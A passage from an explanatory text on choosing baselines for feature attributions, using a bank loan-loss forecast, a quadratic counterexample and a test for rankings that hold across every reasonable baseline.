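For a simpler example, suppose a bank forecasts its losses by multiplying its loans by a default rate. In May it has $5,200 million in loans and a default rate of 2.5 percent, so the forecast is $130 million. In February it had $5,000 million and 2 percent, for a forecast of $100 million. The previous November it had $4,600 million and 3 percent, for a forecast of $138 million. The table shows attributions for the May forecast, in millions of dollars.

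| Baseline | Default rate | Loans | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| February run | 25.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| November run | −24.5 | 16.5 | −8 |
| Average of the two attributions | 0.5 | 10.5 | 11 |

The forecast has risen by $30 million since February, mostly because of the higher default rate. The averaged attribution ranks loans first and gives the default rate almost no credit. Its scores explain the $11 million gap between the May forecast and the average of the two earlier ones. A risk manager who used it to explain the rise since February would blame the wrong input, and adding more past runs would not solve the problem.

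A broader distribution also has a legitimate use here. The forecasting paper notes that it can represent several plausible reference runs, or uncertainty about the first one. If the bank discovered that its February figures were unreliable, it would make sense to average over plausible corrections to them, but not over unrelated earlier runs.

Even with one baseline, the scores can contain sampling noise. With many inputs, a program may have to sample the orders in which it switches them from February's values to May's. Each order gives contributions that add up to exactly $30 million, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. The paper recommends reporting standard errors and continuing to sample until they are small enough for the decision being made.

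Even with the right comparison, people may not be able to tell from a ranking what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and x has a score of +2. Someone might take the large positive score as a reason to raise x further, but any change to x would lower the output. Someone deciding what to change should run the model with the proposed change instead of relying on a ranking.

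#### A ranking that holds for every reasonable baseline

An auditor may want to say that a feature matters more than another whatever reasonable comparison one makes. Let d(r) be the first feature's lead over the second against baseline r, by signed score, and let R be the set of reasonable baselines. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}[d(r)]>0\ \text{for every distribution } D \text{ on } R\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d(r)>0\ \text{for every } r\in R .$$

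The left side implies the right because a single baseline is a distribution with all its weight on one point. A positive average over one distribution therefore doesn't establish the claim, however many baselines are averaged.

Checking the lead against each sampled baseline is better evidence. One exception refutes the claim. If 1,000 random baselines produce no exception, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3 percent of the distribution. This bound does not cover reasonable baselines outside the distribution.

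Few features will pass such a strict test. Income scores zero against any baseline with the same income, so it can't lead there unless the other feature's score is negative. If an auditor counts people with the same income as reasonable baselines, income will almost certainly fail. It may be more useful to exclude baselines whose predictions are close to the applicant's, or to report the share of baselines for which the feature leads.

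A weaker but more practical standard is to agree on a few reasonable populations and compute the averaged ranking for each. If one feature has a higher signed score than another in every population, it also has a higher score in any mixture of them, because averages combine linearly. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, the top two features are the same for all applications and for accepted ones, so both would keep their ranks in any mixture of the two.
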